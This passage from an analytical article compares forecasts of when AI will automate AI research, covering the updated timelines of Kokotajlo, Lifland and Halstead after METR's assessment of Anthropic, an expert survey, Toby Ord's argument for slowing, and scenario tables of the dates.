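| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
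| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They also offered a much simpler calculation, which subtracts 1 from the speed-up that AI gives programmers and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up needed for an Automated Coder at 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

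The forecast date is sensitive to inputs that nobody has measured well. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which Lifland and colleagues derive from surveys of Anthropic's staff, moves the date to November 2027. If the current speed-up is only 1.2, the top of the range they take from METR's latest trial, the date moves to May 2029.

In the same update, they judged that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. They also changed the full model to include the time needed to train a new system before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

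### The November update

Less than three months later, the group brought its dates forward sharply because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from the assessment that AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast, and calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

The figure of 1.7 fits METR's estimates of a doubled pace and an AI share of 80%. Splitting the increase proportionally gives AI a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. Splitting it additively gives a pace without AI of 1.2 times the old one, and so a factor of 2 / 1.2, or 1.67. Both results round to 1.7. If the pace instead rose by a factor of 1.3 or 3, which METR also considers possible, the proportional method gives 1.2 or 2.4.

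Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. If computing power provides half of normal progress and keeps growing as before, software has to improve 2.4 times as fast, and by Greenblatt's formula researchers would have to be about five times as productive.

In August, the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median was previously around 2030, as thezvi reports. The authors give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

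Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
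| Toy model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |

In the model, the main remaining human advantage is *research taste*, the ability to pick promising ideas and experiments. The forecast based on research taste is July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the inputs.

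The simple methods agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. They all extend recent trends, several rely on figures from Anthropic, and staff probably exaggerate how much AI helps them.

The full model gives an earlier date because it lets automation speed up further progress, and because the runs that pass the filter usually start with more research taste, typically that of a median human researcher in September 2026. Few runs produced such a large speed-up, so the filter selects unusual ones, and if METR's estimate is too high, it has kept the wrong ones. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the forecast later, because the runs that met only the November condition tended to be accelerating even faster.

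They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions. They had not yet worked out why their earlier model was wrong.

### Slower forecasts

thezvi accepts most of the evidence but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. One of his reasons is that when growth is exponential, a small error in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. OpenAI's own target is similar, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that sets its own research questions with less human input, which is a lower bar than replacing every researcher.

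The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting contests) expects it in 2047. Together, the experts' figures imply a roughly 40% chance that it arrives by 2050.

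Part of the gap comes from the definition. The panel considered AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI could take over AI research well before it could do that. The survey also came before METR's assessment, and the institute itself thinks recent benchmark results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, and Naam's comparison with real research tasks suggests that benchmarks overstate how much work AI can do reliably.

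Other forecasters expect diminishing returns. Toby Ord, who analysed the mathematics of feedback loops, has predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that companies made quick gains by scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, and can't keep multiplying its scale once it takes up much of the training budget. Even after full automation, the intervals would also lengthen if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than AI could add research effort.

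### If the present pace merely holds

A straight-line extrapolation of research taste, which assumes that the pace stays constant, still gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, so a 2027 date does not depend on continuing acceleration. The extrapolated dates are five to seven months later than the full model's, partly because the full model has a better starting point.

The distance to the stage matters more. The next table starts on 10 November 2026 and measures the remaining distance in months of progress at the current pace. The first row corresponds to the straight-line forecast.

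| Distance at the present pace | Pace falls back to its level before October 2025 | Pace holds | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | April 2028 | August 2027 | June 2027 |
| 18 months | September 2029 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 36 months | July 2032 | November 2029 | June 2028 |

If the stage is only nine months away at a constant pace, continuing acceleration hardly changes the date because it has too little time to build up, but if the stage is 36 months away, acceleration brings the date forward by about 17 months. Someone who fully accepts METR's estimate can therefore still expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2029 if they believe that AI's research taste has four times as far to go as the straight-line forecast assumes.

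All of these dates would also move if developers deliberately slowed down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.
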